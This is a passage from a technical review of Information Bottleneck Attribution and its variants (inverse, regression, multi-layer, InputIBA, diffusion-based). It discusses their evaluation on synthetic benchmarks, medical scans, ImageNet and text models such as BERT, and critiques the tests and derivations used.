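is 1 only when all three match. Convolutional layers then count the matches for each colour, and a softmax turns the counts into probabilities. Each pixel of the most common colour therefore supports the predicted class by the same amount. Pixels of the other three colours count against it, and the background has no effect.

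With the correct answer known, the tester can calculate precision and recall:

precision = Σ|a_i g_i| / Σ|a_i|, recall = Σ|a_i g_i| / Σ|g_i|

Here a_i is the attribution of pixel i, scaled so that the highest score in the map is 1, and g_i is 1 for a relevant pixel and 0 for any other. Precision is the share of the attribution that falls on relevant pixels, and recall is the share of the relevant pixels that the map marks. A map that covers the right patch evenly has a recall of 1 but a precision of about ½, because half the patch is background. This loss of precision is almost unavoidable for IBA and Grad-CAM, because both enlarge a coarse grid to cover the image.

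*AttributionLab* ranks eight methods by their F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. When only supporting pixels counted as relevant, IBA came second, behind LIME and ahead of guided backpropagation and extremal perturbations. Grad-CAM came last. For pixels that count against the predicted colour, the paper sets IBA's precision and recall to zero because IBA never produces a negative score.

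*AttributionLab* attributes the lack of negative scores to the sigmoid in the mask, but IBA's scores are KL divergences, so they couldn't be negative even without the sigmoid. A map without negative scores could still mark opposing pixels as relevant, but IBA's objective favours discarding them, as with the car beside the locomotive. In another ranking, for a slightly different version of the network, supporting and opposing pixels both counted as relevant, and IBA came last of eight methods.

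The second network counts the white pixels in a black-and-white image and outputs the remainder after division by 30. An image with 100 white pixels gives 10. Every white pixel is equally relevant, and LRP, DeepSHAP and integrated gradients found nearly all of them. IBA came ninth of 11, ahead of only a constant map and a random one. *AttributionLab* suggests that IBA's cross-entropy loss works better for choosing between several classes than for this task, which may need a different objective. Blurring lowers IBA's precision on this test too.

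The two sides also define relevance differently. Ten white pixels give the same remainder as 100, so a mask that preserves the output could discard 90 of them, which would limit its recall to 0.1. A mask could also discard many relevant pixels for the dominant-colour network. Its class scores are pixel counts, so ten pixels of the right colour and none of the others produce a probability above 99.9%. IBA did well there anyway, probably because its penalty is low for faint masks, which favours spreading the evidence over many equal pixels. The test then rescales each map by its highest score, so a faint but even map still gets full credit.

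### Checking the removal tests

*AttributionLab* can also show whether the usual removal tests rank methods correctly. Real networks may respond unpredictably to colours they have never seen, so the dominant-colour network has extra channels that react to any unknown colour and disturb the counts. Black is one of these colours, although it looks almost the same as the background. When the tests replaced pixels with black, their rankings of the eight methods had the following correlations with the F1 ranking:

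| Network | Insertion | Deletion | Sensitivity-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacts to unknown colours | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Ignores unknown colours | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.81 |

On the network that reacts to unknown colours, insertion scores ranked the methods in an order almost unrelated to the correct one. IBA came second by F1 score but seventh by insertion and last by deletion. Eight methods is a small sample for a rank correlation, but the result weakens insertion scores as evidence both for and against IBA. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) chooses between tests in a similar way, by comparing existing measures with known maps on a synthetic dataset.

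Replacement colours cause problems for attribution methods too. Integrated gradients became much more precise when their baseline was the dark grey background instead of black. IBA doesn't require choosing a colour, because its noise resembles ordinary activations.

A test with a known answer can still overrate a method if the relevant feature is conspicuous. *Feature salience* (2026) warns that artificial lesions inserted into medical scans often stand out from the surrounding tissue, so a method that merely highlights striking structures may score well. The null-feature test guards against this because N is as conspicuous as A. The dominant-colour network also guards against it when only supporting pixels count, because all four patches stand out from the background.

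### COVID-19 on CT scans

A mask that keeps only one of two locomotives still shows a locomotive, but a doctor who wants to know how far a disease has spread needs a mask that shows all of it.

In *Information Bottleneck Attribution for Visual Explanations of Diagnosis and Prognosis*, Demir, Irmakci and colleagues (2021) applied IBA to lung CT scans. They trained a classifier to distinguish scans with signs of COVID-19 from healthy ones, then used the IBA maps to locate the lesions. This would save radiologists from outlining lesions by hand to produce training data. The scans came from a collection of 1,110 studies from Moscow hospitals.

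Four physicians compared IBA with Grad-CAM on 30 scans. They preferred IBA in most cases and called a few a tie. In a second round, they rated most of the IBA maps as satisfactory and a few as partial or poor. Grad-CAM tended to mark too large an area and also marked lesions in a healthy scan.

Demir and colleagues report that IBA, by contrast, tends to underestimate the affected region, which they consider understandable because the method minimises information. This matters for judging severity. In the Moscow collection, a case is mild if up to 25% of the lung is affected and moderate if 25% to 50% is affected. If 40% of a lung were affected and the map showed only half of that, a moderate case would look mild.

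The physicians judged how well the maps matched the lesions, which doesn't establish how well the maps identified the features the classifier used. The classifier was also weak. It was right for 73.9% of the test scans, but about 77% of the scans in the collection show signs of COVID-19, so labelling every scan positive would have been more accurate.

### Three variants for chest X-rays

Khakzar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining COVID-19 and Thoracic Pathology Model Predictions by Identifying Informative Input Features*, developed three variants of IBA for chest X-rays. The first, inverse IBA, deals directly with redundant evidence. It reverses the role of the mask in the prediction term:

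Z_inv = λε + (1 − λ)R

L_inv = β L_I − L_CE(Z_inv)

IBA now works as a deletion method instead of a preservation method. Noise replaces the activation wherever λ is high, and the minus sign makes the optimiser search for a mask that ruins the prediction. The information term L_I is unchanged and still pushes λ towards zero, so λ rises only where removing the signal harms the prediction.

In the OR example, where either of two inputs is enough, the expected output under the inverse mask is 1 − λ₁λ₂/4. Masking only one input doesn't change the output, so the optimiser has to mark both or neither. In one X-ray, inverse IBA marked both sides of an enlarged heart. In another, plain IBA found two regions with the highest severity score, while inverse IBA found all the regions with that score and one with a low score.

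Inverse IBA can miss predictive regions when evidence works only in combination, although Khakzar and colleagues conclude that it identifies all of them. Suppose the output is x₁x₂, so that both inputs are necessary. Replacing one input with noise lowers the expected output from 1 to ½, and replacing the other as well lowers it only to ¼. With a large enough penalty, inverse IBA marks only one input, whereas a mask that has to preserve the output must include both.

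The new loss may also reward preserving evidence against the class while removing evidence for it, because −L_CE keeps falling as the probability of the class approaches zero.

The second variant, regression IBA, explains networks that output a number instead of a class. The example is a network trained on the BrixIA dataset, in which each lung has three regions with severity scores from 0 to 3. The network learns only the total, from 0 to 18. If f is its output and y is the correct total, the prediction term can take three forms:

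- L_MSE = (f(Z) − y)² keeps the output close to the correct total. For a patient with a low total, it can mark healthy regions, because they help to keep the output near zero.
- L_RM = f(Z)², which the optimiser would have to maximise, favours regions with high severity.
- L_DV = (f(Z) − f(R))² keeps the output close to what the network predicted without noise.

Like the rate-distortion loss, L_DV penalises changes in both directions, so the optimiser can't freely discard evidence that lowers the score.

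Using regression IBA, Khakzar and colleagues found that the network had learned something about the severity of individual regions, although its training labels gave only the total. The pixel-wise correlation between the maps and the regional scores was 0.48 and 0.44 for two of the losses, compared with almost zero for random maps. The paper labels both values L_MSE, apparently by mistake, so it is unclear which loss did better.

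The third variant, multi-layer IBA, produces finer maps. Early layers have finer grids, but their maps include regions without predictive information because the Gaussian approximation is less accurate there. Multi-layer IBA fits a separate mask at each of three depths, turns each map into a yes-or-no map with a threshold T, and keeps only what they have in common:

T(IBA₁) ∩ T(IBA₂) ∩ T(IBA₃)

Intersecting the thresholded masks from different layers removes false marks but can't restore missing evidence. If one layer's mask keeps only the lesion in the left lung and another's keeps only the one in the right, the intersection is empty. Thresholding also discards the scores, which are measured in bits.

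Khakzar and colleagues compared the maps with regions that experts had marked. They divided the area the two share by the total area they cover, so a perfect match scores 1. NIH ChestX-ray8 contains eight kinds of findings, and the BrixIA columns are for a classifier that detects three levels of severity.

| Method | NIH | BrixIA, severity 0 or 1 | BrixIA, severity 2 | BrixIA, severity 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
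| Grad-CAM | 0.077 | 0.110 | 0.000 | 0.011 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.076 | 0.176 | 0.130 | 0.140 |
| Gradient | 0.114 | 0.040 | 0.019 | 0.052 |
| IBA | 0.114 | 0.145 | 0.130 | 0.222 |
| Inverse IBA | 0.088 | 0.194 | 0.245 | 0.243 |
| Multi-layer IBA | 0.189 | 0.171 | 0.257 | 0.257 |

Inverse IBA scores higher than plain IBA in all three BrixIA columns but lower on the NIH images. This may be because the correct answer in BrixIA includes every region with the same severity, so a map scores higher when it finds all of them. An NIH box surrounds a particular finding, and a map scores lower if it marks evidence elsewhere, even if the network uses that evidence. Multi-layer IBA has the best score in three of the four columns, but all the overlaps are low.

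Low overlap can come from the network as well as the method. When Khakzar and colleagues retrained the NIH classifier with more weight on rare findings, the average overlap of inverse IBA's maps rose from 0.024 to 0.065. The area under the classifier's ROC curve, which is 1 for perfect detection, hardly changed, going from 0.790 to 0.788. The method was the same in both cases, so the difference in overlap came from what the two networks had learned.

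Inverse IBA also did better than plain IBA on a deletion test. This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because inverse IBA searches for regions whose removal harms the prediction, which is nearly what the test measures.

### Single blood cells

*Pixel-Level Explanation of Multiple Instance Learning Models in Biomedical Single Cell Images* (Sadafi, Adonkina and colleagues, 2023) studies networks that diagnose types of leukaemia from images of a patient's white blood cells. The network gives each cell a weight and combines the cells into one diagnosis. The weights show which cells matter most, and an attribution map can show which parts of those cells matter. Using many cells adds another kind of redundancy, because a diagnosis based on 150 cells may stay the same if any one of them is removed.

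Sadafi and colleagues compared Grad-CAM, LRP, IBA and InputIBA, a version of IBA that masks pixels, on two datasets with more than 100,000 cell images in total. For IBA, they tried every convolutional layer in the main part of the network and chose an earlier one than usual, which gave better results.

No method was best on both datasets. On the first, Grad-CAM did best on both remove-and-retrain and the insertion and deletion tests. On the second, LRP and IBA led on remove-and-retrain, and InputIBA and LRP led on insertion and deletion. IBA's maps for the first dataset often included the red blood cells around the white blood cell. For the second, they picked out abnormal cytoplasm and structures in the nucleus, some of which matched an expert's annotations.

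Without a known answer, it is unclear whether the red cells were an error or something the network used. The removal tests can't show which, because replacing pixels easily distorts the subtle patterns in medical images. For this reason, *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) does not treat such tests as a measure of faithfulness in its medical experiments. Different methods scored best on the two leukaemia datasets, and this may be due to the tests as much as to the methods.

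## Moving the bottleneck to the input pixels

An IBA map of a 224 × 224 photograph starts as a 28 × 28 grid, and interpolation fills in everything finer. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*, Zhang, Khakzar and colleagues show why we can't get a sharper map just by moving the bottleneck to an earlier layer, where the grid has more cells, or to the pixels themselves.

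Zhang and colleagues use a photograph of a broom as their example, with VGG-16 as the classifier. When they place the bottleneck at the eighth convolutional layer, as Schulz and colleagues did, the map marks the broom but also a trash can and other areas. They call these areas irrelevant, although the network might well treat a trash can as a sign of a broom. As they move the bottleneck towards the first layer, the information spreads evenly over the picture and the broom fades from the map.

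They blame the information penalty L_I, which overestimates the mutual information more in early layers. L_I treats every value as an independent Gaussian, but neighbouring pixels usually have similar values. Suppose every pixel in an 8 × 8 patch of wall has the same brightness, which follows a Gaussian distribution across photographs. With independent noise on each pixel at λ = 0.5, the 64 noisy pixels together hold 3 bits about the patch, but L_I counts each pixel separately and gives 41 bits. Because the penalty is too high, the optimiser replaces more of the picture with noise, including the broom.

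Lowering β can't correct the overestimate everywhere, because its size varies across the image. It is larger for a plain wall than for the bristles of a broom, since the wall is more repetitive, so no single β suits both. Choosing a layer therefore means accepting either a blurred map or a distorted one.

### From a deep mask to a pixel mask

Zhang and colleagues' method, InputIBA, first finds the important evidence in a deep layer, where the Gaussian assumption is more accurate. It then searches for the pixels that produce this evidence.

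The first stage applies ordinary IBA at the eighth convolutional layer, with the 10 updates that Schulz and colleagues recommend. It produces a mask λ* and a bottleneck variable Z* = λ*R + (1 − λ*)ε.

The second stage adds noise to the photograph x instead:

Z_G = λ_G x + (1 − λ_G)ε_G

The mask λ_G has a value for every pixel. The layers below the deep bottleneck, f, compute f(Z_G) from the noisy photograph. InputIBA adjusts λ_G, along with the mean and spread of the noise, until f(Z_G) has nearly the same distribution as Z*.

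The two distributions are hard to compare because their samples are random and no noisy photograph corresponds to a particular sample of Z*. InputIBA therefore trains a second network, the discriminator, to tell samples of f(Z_G) from 200 samples of Z*, while the optimiser changes λ_G to make them harder to tell apart. This adversarial setup, a Wasserstein GAN, measures roughly how far the samples of one distribution would have to move to match the other.

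The match is probably never exact, because IBA draws separate noise for every activation in the deep layer, while noise in one pixel disturbs every cell and channel whose window contains that pixel. λ_G is the closest approximation to the deep mask that pixel noise can achieve.

In the third stage, InputIBA puts a bottleneck on the pixels, Z = λx + (1 − λ)ε, and minimises the usual loss L_CE + β L_I for 60 updates. To compute L_I, ordinary IBA compares Z with pure noise, which is what Z would be if the mask let nothing through. InputIBA instead compares Z with what it would be if the bottleneck received Z_G rather than the photograph. The mask λ_G therefore acts as a prior, and pixels that it already lets through add little to the penalty.

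### What the new penalty measures

With z = (x − μ)/σ as before, the penalty for one pixel value is

KL = ln[(1 − λ_Gλ)/(1 − λ)] + (1 − λ)²/[2(1 − λ_Gλ)²] + z²λ²(1 − λ_G)²/[2(1 − λ_Gλ)²] − ½

The logarithm compares the standard deviation of the noise in the reference, (1 − λ_Gλ)σ, with that of the noise in Z, (1 − λ)σ. It grows as the final mask removes noise that the reference still contains. The second term and the −½ together offset part of this growth, and equal noise levels add nothing to the penalty. The third term measures how far the pixel's value shifts the mean of Z from that of the reference, and is larger for unusual pixels.

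The expression reduces to IBA's formula at λ_G = 0, where letting an ordinary pixel (z = 1) through at λ = 0.9 adds 3.19 bits. The same pixel adds 2.24 bits at λ_G = 0.5, 0.57 bits at λ_G = 0.9 and nothing at λ_G = 1.

A pixel can therefore pass through unaltered without penalty. This version of L_I is no longer an upper bound on the mutual information, because InputIBA's reference distribution depends on the photograph and the bound requires one that doesn't. InputIBA's L_I measures only the information beyond the prior. These divergences couldn't serve as scores, because the pixels the prior lets through most fully would score near zero. The map that Zhang and colleagues show for the broom is the final mask, which has values between 0 and 1 rather than values in bits.

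Their derivation also adds the standard deviations of the two noise sources, which is correct only if both use the same random draw. For independent noise, the variances would add, and at λ = λ_G = 0.5 the reference would have a variance of 0.31σ² instead of 0.56σ². The formula also treats pixels as independent of one another, a simplification that Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

To support the cross-entropy term, they prove that, for small changes around one photograph, the mask with the lowest cross-entropy also maximises I(Y;Z), the information about the label. The proof assumes that all these nearby photographs have the same label. But if the label never varies, I(Y;Z) is zero for every mask, so the theorem can't distinguish a good mask from a bad one. Cross-entropy is still a sensible measure of whether the prediction survives.

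A zero score has a clearer meaning in InputIBA than in ordinary IBA, where a pixel whose own cell scores zero may still influence the classifier through neighbouring cells. InputIBA replaces the pixel itself with noise, so no later layer can use it. The drawback, as with other pixel masks, is that the network's first layers receive an altered image, in this case one speckled with noise.

InputIBA can also repeat omissions from the deep mask. If the mask omits one of two locomotives, λ_G is likely to be low over that locomotive, and the final bottleneck incurs nearly the full penalty for restoring it. The pixel map will then probably show only the other locomotive, in finer detail than the deep mask.

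### Results for InputIBA

Zhang and colleagues designed the effective heat ratio, a bounding-box measure that takes account of the attribution scores as well as their order. At each threshold, they keep only the pixels that score above it, add up the attribution of those inside the box and divide by the total number of pixels kept. The measure is the area under the curve of this ratio over all thresholds. They computed it on 1,000 ImageNet photographs whose boxes cover less than a third of the picture, and ran the insertion and deletion tests on 2,000 photographs.

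| Method | Heat ratio | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InputIBA | 0.476 | 0.710 | 0.045 |
| Extremal perturbations | 0.421 | 0.676 | 0.135 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.421 | 0.529 | 0.132 |
| IBA | 0.356 | 0.713 | 0.090 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.283 | 0.703 | 0.133 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.183 | 0.430 | 0.196 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.155 | 0.358 | 0.210 |

InputIBA leads in heat ratio by much more than the standard errors, which are at most 0.007. But guided backpropagation ties for second, even though its maps change little when random weights replace the trained ones. A high heat ratio is therefore weak evidence that a map is faithful to the network, and Zhang and colleagues describe it as a measure of how well people can interpret a map.

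The ratio also depends on the scale of the scores. In two of their synthetic examples, the map is zero outside the box, but the score throughout the box is 1 in the first and 0.25 in the second. The two maps rank the pixels identically, but the second gets a much lower heat ratio. Comparisons between methods with different units therefore depend on how the tester rescales their maps.

InputIBA and IBA are tied on insertion, since the gap of 0.003 is smaller than the standard errors. InputIBA's advantage is entirely in deletion, where it halves IBA's area. This may be because it locates the evidence more precisely, or because blackening scattered pixels disrupts the network more than blackening a smooth region does. Insertion, which is less sensitive to such damage, shows no gain.

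InputIBA passed the weight-randomisation test because its maps quickly lost their resemblance to the original as the network's weights were randomised. On sensitivity-n, it had the highest correlation of all the methods when the test removed more than about 100 pixels.

For remove-and-retrain (ROAR), Zhang and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images, to limit the computation needed for retraining. With integrated gradients, DeepSHAP and guided backpropagation, accuracy didn't fall until 70% of the pixels were gone. It fell earlier with the other four methods, of which Grad-CAM and extremal perturbations did slightly better than IBA and InputIBA.

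Zhang and colleagues suspected that the two top-scoring methods benefited from their smooth maps. When they blurred the InputIBA maps, InputIBA's result became similar to those of the two methods. The test had therefore rewarded smoothness itself, as *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* later found for ROAD. A network may be able to reconstruct isolated missing pixels from their neighbours, but not a whole missing region.

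InputIBA takes 24 seconds to make a map for one 224 × 224 photograph with VGG-16, so 1,000 maps take nearly seven hours. Zhang and colleagues concede that the method is more complex than Grad-CAM, and slower than IBA because of the extra optimisation. But InputIBA doesn't need a hidden layer arranged like the input, so they could also apply it to film reviews. They advise caution in using either version of IBA, because it is unclear whether conclusions from one attribution method would hold with another.

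Another way to get finer maps is to combine IBA with a method that already works at the level of pixels. Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) combine it with LRP in *Improve interpretability of Information Bottlenecks for Attribution with Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, and call the result Relevance-IBA. They report that its maps are more accurate and bring out an object's contours and small details. Sharp contours from LRP need more scrutiny because LRP did poorly on the weight-randomisation test.

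### Information as an integral over noise levels

InputIBA changes the reference distribution but still assumes that pixels are Gaussian and independent. Diffusion models offer a way to avoid both assumptions. They generate images by removing noise, which they learn to do by estimating the noise added to a picture. The error of the best possible estimate is directly related to mutual information.

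In *Mutual Information and Minimum Mean-square Error in Gaussian Channels* (2005), Guo, Shamai and Verdú proved the relation. Let Z = √γ x + ε, where the noise ε has variance 1 and γ is the signal-to-noise ratio. Then, in nats,

dI(x;Z)/dγ = ½ mmse(γ)

I(x;Z) = ½ ∫₀^γ mmse(t) dt

The minimum mean-square error, mmse(γ), is the average squared error of the best possible estimate of x from Z. A stronger signal adds little information if this error is small, because Z already determines x almost exactly, and adds more if x is still uncertain.

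For a single Gaussian value with variance 1, the error is 1/(1 + γ) and the integral is ½ ln(1 + γ). At γ = 1, where signal and noise are equally strong, this gives 0.35 nats, or 0.5 bits. The theorem holds for any signal with finite variance, but the Gaussian formula can be far off for other distributions. For example, a pixel that is either black or white holds at most 1 bit, but the formula gives 1.7 bits at γ = 10.

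The theorem also accounts for repetition. In the patch of wall, the best estimate of one pixel uses all 64 noisy values, so the total error is 64/(1 + 64γ). The integral up to γ = 1 gives the correct total of 3 bits, which L_I overestimated as 41.

Guo and colleagues' result is an average over all signals. Kong, Brekelmans and Ver Steeg (2023), in *Information-Theoretic Diffusion*, extend it to a single photograph:

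d/dγ D_KL( P(Z|x) ‖ P(Z) ) = ½ mmse(x, γ)

Here mmse(x, γ) is the error of the best estimator on that photograph. The left side contains the divergence that IBA can't compute, with the actual P(Z) in place of the Gaussian Q(Z). But a trained network only approximates the best estimator, so its average error is higher than the best estimator's, and integrating that error overestimates the information.

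In *Interpretable Diffusion via Information Decomposition*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2023) split the information into one share per pixel, which is possible because a squared error is a sum over pixels. They apply this to image generators, comparing the error with and without a word in the caption to find which pixels the word is informative about. Each estimate subtracts one network's error from another's, so it could be too high or too low.

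### A diffusion model as the bottleneck

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models for Attribution*, use this theory to explain a classifier. In the notation used for IBA, their bottleneck is

Z = λx + √(1 − λ²) ε

with γ = λ²/(1 − λ²). The squares of the two weights add up to 1, so Z, unlike IBA's mixture, keeps the variance of a standardised pixel at every noise level.

A U-Net, a network that takes an image and outputs another of the same size, produces log γ for each colour value of each pixel. Chen and colleagues train it on the photograph they want to explain, with the loss

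L = L_CE + β · mean(log γ)

This loss uses the signal-to-noise ratio instead of the mutual information, because lowering γ always lowers the information. The paper describes minimising one as equivalent to minimising the other.

The penalty and the information move in the same direction, but at different rates. For a Gaussian pixel, lowering log γ from 5 to 0 removes 3.1 bits. Lowering it from −5 to −10 removes less than 0.005 bits but reduces the penalty by the same amount. The loss also has no minimum unless something limits the U-Net's output, because log γ can keep falling wherever the picture doesn't affect the classifier's output. Nor does the loss account for repetition between pixels, the problem that the integral solves. The optimisation is therefore closer to methods that penalise the size of a mask than to an information bottleneck.

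Mutual information enters only when Chen and colleagues draw the map. They train a second U-Net to estimate the added noise at many noise levels, and then give pixel value i the score

a_i = ½ ∫₀^(log γ_i) (ε_i − ε̂_i)² d(log γ)

where ε̂_i is the network's estimate of the noise ε_i. Integrating over log γ instead of γ is valid when the network estimates the noise, but the lower limit appears to be wrong. No signal means γ = 0, so log γ should start at minus infinity. Starting at zero leaves out everything up to the point where signal and noise are equally strong, which is 0.5 bits for a Gaussian pixel. Any value with log γ below zero gets a negative score. The map may still rank pixels sensibly, but its scores aren't the amounts of information that the theorem defines.

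The training data for the second U-Net matters too. The theorem requires an estimator for photographs in general, but the published algorithm lists a single image as its input. A network trained on only one photograph could memorise it, and its error would then approach zero even for pixels that are hard to predict.

### Measured against IBA and InputIBA

Chen and colleagues tested the method on VGG-16. Their main test starts from an image of pure noise and restores the photograph's colour values in order of importance until the classifier is 90% confident. The table gives the average share of values that had to be restored, across 1,000 ImageNet photographs, together with three other results. The last two columns show how many of the restored values lay inside the object's bounding box or its exact outline.

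| Method | Values needed | Insertion minus deletion | Inside box | Inside outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion method | 2.5% | 0.854 | 0.998 | 0.511 |
| InputIBA | 13.2% | 0.841 | 0.998 | 0.468 |
| IBA | 16.5% | 0.774 | 0.997 | 0.488 |
| Guided backpropagation | 99.2% | 0.152 | 0.698 | 0.078 |
| Integrated gradients | 99.5% | 0.156 | 0.691 | 0.079 |

The biggest difference is in the first column. A 224 × 224 photograph has 150,528 colour values, and the diffusion method needs about 3,800 of them, compared with about 25,000 for IBA. But the test measures almost exactly what the diffusion method optimises, which is a confident prediction from a few values surrounded by noise. IBA optimises with noise in a deeper layer, and enlarging its grid makes it mark whole regions.

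The optimiser can choose each colour of each pixel separately, so these few values may also be enough because they form a pattern that triggers the class "locomotive" without showing much of a locomotive. As with IBA, fitting masks for classes absent from the photograph would show how easily this happens.

The lead over InputIBA on insertion and deletion is only 0.013, and the results depend heavily on the details of the test. Guided backpropagation had a difference of 0.397 in Zhang and colleagues' version, which turned deleted pixels black, but only 0.152 in this one, which replaced them with noise.

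The bounding boxes don't separate the three leading methods. Chen and colleagues say this is because the boxes are too large, and the table supports their explanation. Integrated gradients needs nearly every value in the picture, so its score of 0.691 is roughly the share of the picture that the boxes cover. The researchers therefore also used FSS-1000, a dataset with exact object outlines.

On FSS-1000, the diffusion method scores 0.511 and IBA 0.488, while InputIBA scores lower than both despite its finer maps. The comparison favours methods that need few values, because a small set fits inside an outline more easily. By the same reasoning as for the boxes, the objects in FSS-1000 probably cover only about 8% of the picture. If IBA needs 16.5% of the values there too, about half of them must lie outside the object however good the map is. The diffusion method's 2.5% would easily fit inside,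 but nearly half of its values still lie outside, either because VGG-16 relies on the surroundings or because the map is wrong about them.

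## Text models: BERT, recurrent networks and language models

A text model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. BERT, which Google released in 2018, has 12 layers, and each layer outputs 768 numbers for every token. A layer's output is therefore a grid, with positions in the text along one side and features along the other. IBA can mask this grid just as it masks the grid of activations for a photograph.

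### A bottleneck after one layer of BERT

Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2020) applied IBA to BERT, a transformer network, in *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers*. They first trained BERT to classify texts, then inserted the bottleneck after a single layer. Each of the 768 numbers at each position has its own mask value λ.

The optimisation uses the settings from image classification, but the mask has no blur. In image networks, the blur prevents a grid of dots caused by layers that skip positions, and BERT has no such layers. To get one score per token, Jiang and colleagues add up the KL divergences of the token's 768 features, as IBA does across the channels of a cell in a photograph. Their rule of thumb for the trade-off weight is β ≈ 10 · L_CE/L_I, which makes the information penalty about ten times the cross-entropy.

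### Removing the highest-scoring words

Jiang and colleagues compared IBA with integrated gradients, LIME and a random ranking on four datasets. IMDB contains film reviews labelled positive or negative. MNLI and RTE contain pairs of sentences labelled by whether one follows from the other, and MNLI also has a label for pairs that contradict each other. AG News contains news articles labelled by topic.

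For each text, they removed the highest-scoring tokens, ran the original BERT on the rest and measured how much the probability of the target class dropped. The table gives the average drop after removing the top 11% of tokens. "Matched" means the test texts come from the same genres as the training texts.

| Method | IMDB | MNLI matched | MNLI mismatched | RTE | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
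| Random | 0.011 | 0.106 | 0.106 | 0.012 | 0.008 |
| LIME | 0.038 | 0.244 | 0.260 | 0.014 | 0.033 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.090 | 0.226 | 0.233 | 0.043 | 0.036 |
| IBA | 0.229 | 0.374 | 0.367 | 0.059 | 0.029 |

IBA performs much better than the other methods on IMDB and MNLI. On IMDB film reviews, removing the tokens it ranks highest lowers the probability by 0.229, two and a half times the drop with integrated gradients.

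The lead on RTE is much weaker evidence. The test used only 277 pairs, and Jiang and colleagues report no measure of uncertainty. If the difference between two methods varied from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error of its average would be 0.018, larger than the gap of 0.016.

On AG News, IBA is the weakest of the three methods, although Jiang and colleagues claim better results on all four datasets. None of the methods harms the classifier much there. A report on a football match contains many words that reveal its topic, so the classifier can still recognise the topic after losing a ninth of them. IBA may also score some of these words low because the others are enough to identify the topic.

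### An uneven comparison

Jiang and colleagues gave the methods they compared with IBA little computation. They used 10 steps to approximate the integral in integrated gradients and 100 altered texts per explanation for LIME, citing limited graphics memory in both cases. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* uses 50 steps for integrated gradients. Limited memory needn't restrict the number of steps, since a program can compute them in small batches.

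Explaining 25,000 texts took about 10 hours with IBA, 13 hours with LIME and 2 hours with integrated gradients. At that rate, integrated gradients with 50 steps would have taken about as long as IBA. An equal-time comparison would therefore have been possible and might have narrowed the gap.

LIME was probably affected more. It estimates a coefficient for each word from the altered texts, and a film review often has more than 200 words, so 100 altered texts can't determine all the coefficients. This would explain why LIME beats integrated gradients on the short sentence pairs of MNLI but falls far behind on IMDB.

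IBA also had the advantage of tuning. Jiang and colleagues compared layers for the bottleneck on 1,000 IMDB test reviews, using the same removal test they used to compare the methods, whereas integrated gradients and LIME have no layer to choose. They put the bottleneck after layer 9 for three of the datasets and after layer 10 for RTE, where they also used a β ten times as large.

### How the layer and β change the map

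IBA worked best with the bottleneck after layer 1, 8 or 9. Apart from layers 8 and 9, later bottlenecks generally gave worse results. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the tokens are still distinct after layer 1, so the map probably shows the sentiment of single words. For layers 8 and 9, they cite earlier work in which BERT could stop after one of these layers and classify almost as well as with all 12. They conclude that these layers contain much of the information needed for the prediction.

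Their examples are consistent with this. In a positive film review, "liked" and "intrigued" have the highest scores at most layers. In a pair of contradictory sentences, "never" stands out only from layer 7 onwards, so someone who saw only the layer 3 map might conclude that "never" didn't matter.

If β is too small, the map stops depending on the prediction. At β ≤ 10⁻⁶, the removal test gave about the same result as ranking tokens by their activations alone. This happens because, with almost no penalty, all mask values stay near their starting point of 0.993. At that value, the score formula gives 4.5 nats for an activation at its mean and 6.5 nats for an activation two standard deviations away. All tokens then score high, and their scores differ only by how unusual their activations are.

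Text length also complicates the choice of β. Photographs all have the same number of activations at a given layer, but a review of 400 tokens has ten times as many as a sentence pair of 40. If L_I is a sum over all activations, as in the formula, the same β penalises a long text much more heavily than a short one. This may be why RTE needed a larger β than the film reviews, although MNLI, which also has short texts, used the same value as IMDB.

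### A position is not a word

IBA scores the vectors at a layer, but by a late layer of BERT, the vector at position 5 contains information about other words as well as word 5. In each layer, an operation called attention updates the vector at every position with a weighted sum of information from all positions. This lets BERT interpret a word in its context.

In the sentence "The film was never dull", the input has "never" at position 4 and "dull" at position 5. Attention in a middle layer might copy the negation into position 5, so that the vector there represents "never dull", which is praise. If the later layers take the sentiment from position 5, the classifier still predicts "positive" when noise replaces the vector at position 4 after that layer.

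IBA at layer 9 would then give position 5 a high score and position 4 a score near zero. The low score is correct for the layer, because the network no longer needs the vector at position 4, but it does not measure the importance of the word "never". Without that word, the sentence is "The film was dull", and a working classifier would change its prediction. Someone who treated these as scores for words would wrongly conclude that the classifier had ignored "never" and called the review positive because of "dull".

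This problem is milder in image classifiers because each cell responds only to a limited window around it. In BERT, any position can receive information from any other, starting with the first layer.

The problem is greatest after the last layer, because BERT's classifier uses only the vector of a marker at the start of the text. A bottleneck after this layer could replace every word's vector with noise without affecting the prediction. Positions therefore represent words least reliably in the deepest layers, which fits the general decline in IBA's results with depth.

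The good results at layers 8 and 9 show that positions there still largely correspond to their words. The test removes words, so if the positions were thoroughly mixed, the map would do no better than a random one. But a good result doesn't rule out errors like the one with "never". A map that missed the negation could still do well, because removing "dull" would also harm the prediction.

*FrugalPrompt* (2025), which uses token scores to shorten prompts, describes two methods that estimate the mixing directly. GlobEnc estimates how much each input token contributes to each output position of a layer, including the part of a vector that bypasses attention. Attention rollout then combines the layers by multiplying their tables of contributions.

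Mixing between positions can build up quickly. If every layer kept 80% of a position's content and took the rest evenly from the other positions of a long text, only about 13% (0.8⁹) of the content after nine layers would never have left its position. One could use a table of how much each word contributed to each position's vector to pass IBA's scores back from positions to words, but only roughly. The table gives the share of the whole vector that came from "never", for example, while the mask may have kept just the features that carry the negation.

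### A recurrent network

Zhang and colleagues tested IBA on an LSTM, an older kind of text network that processes words in order and updates a running state after each one. They trained a four-layer LSTM on IMDB, placed the bottleneck after its last layer, and used the score at each position as the score of the word there.

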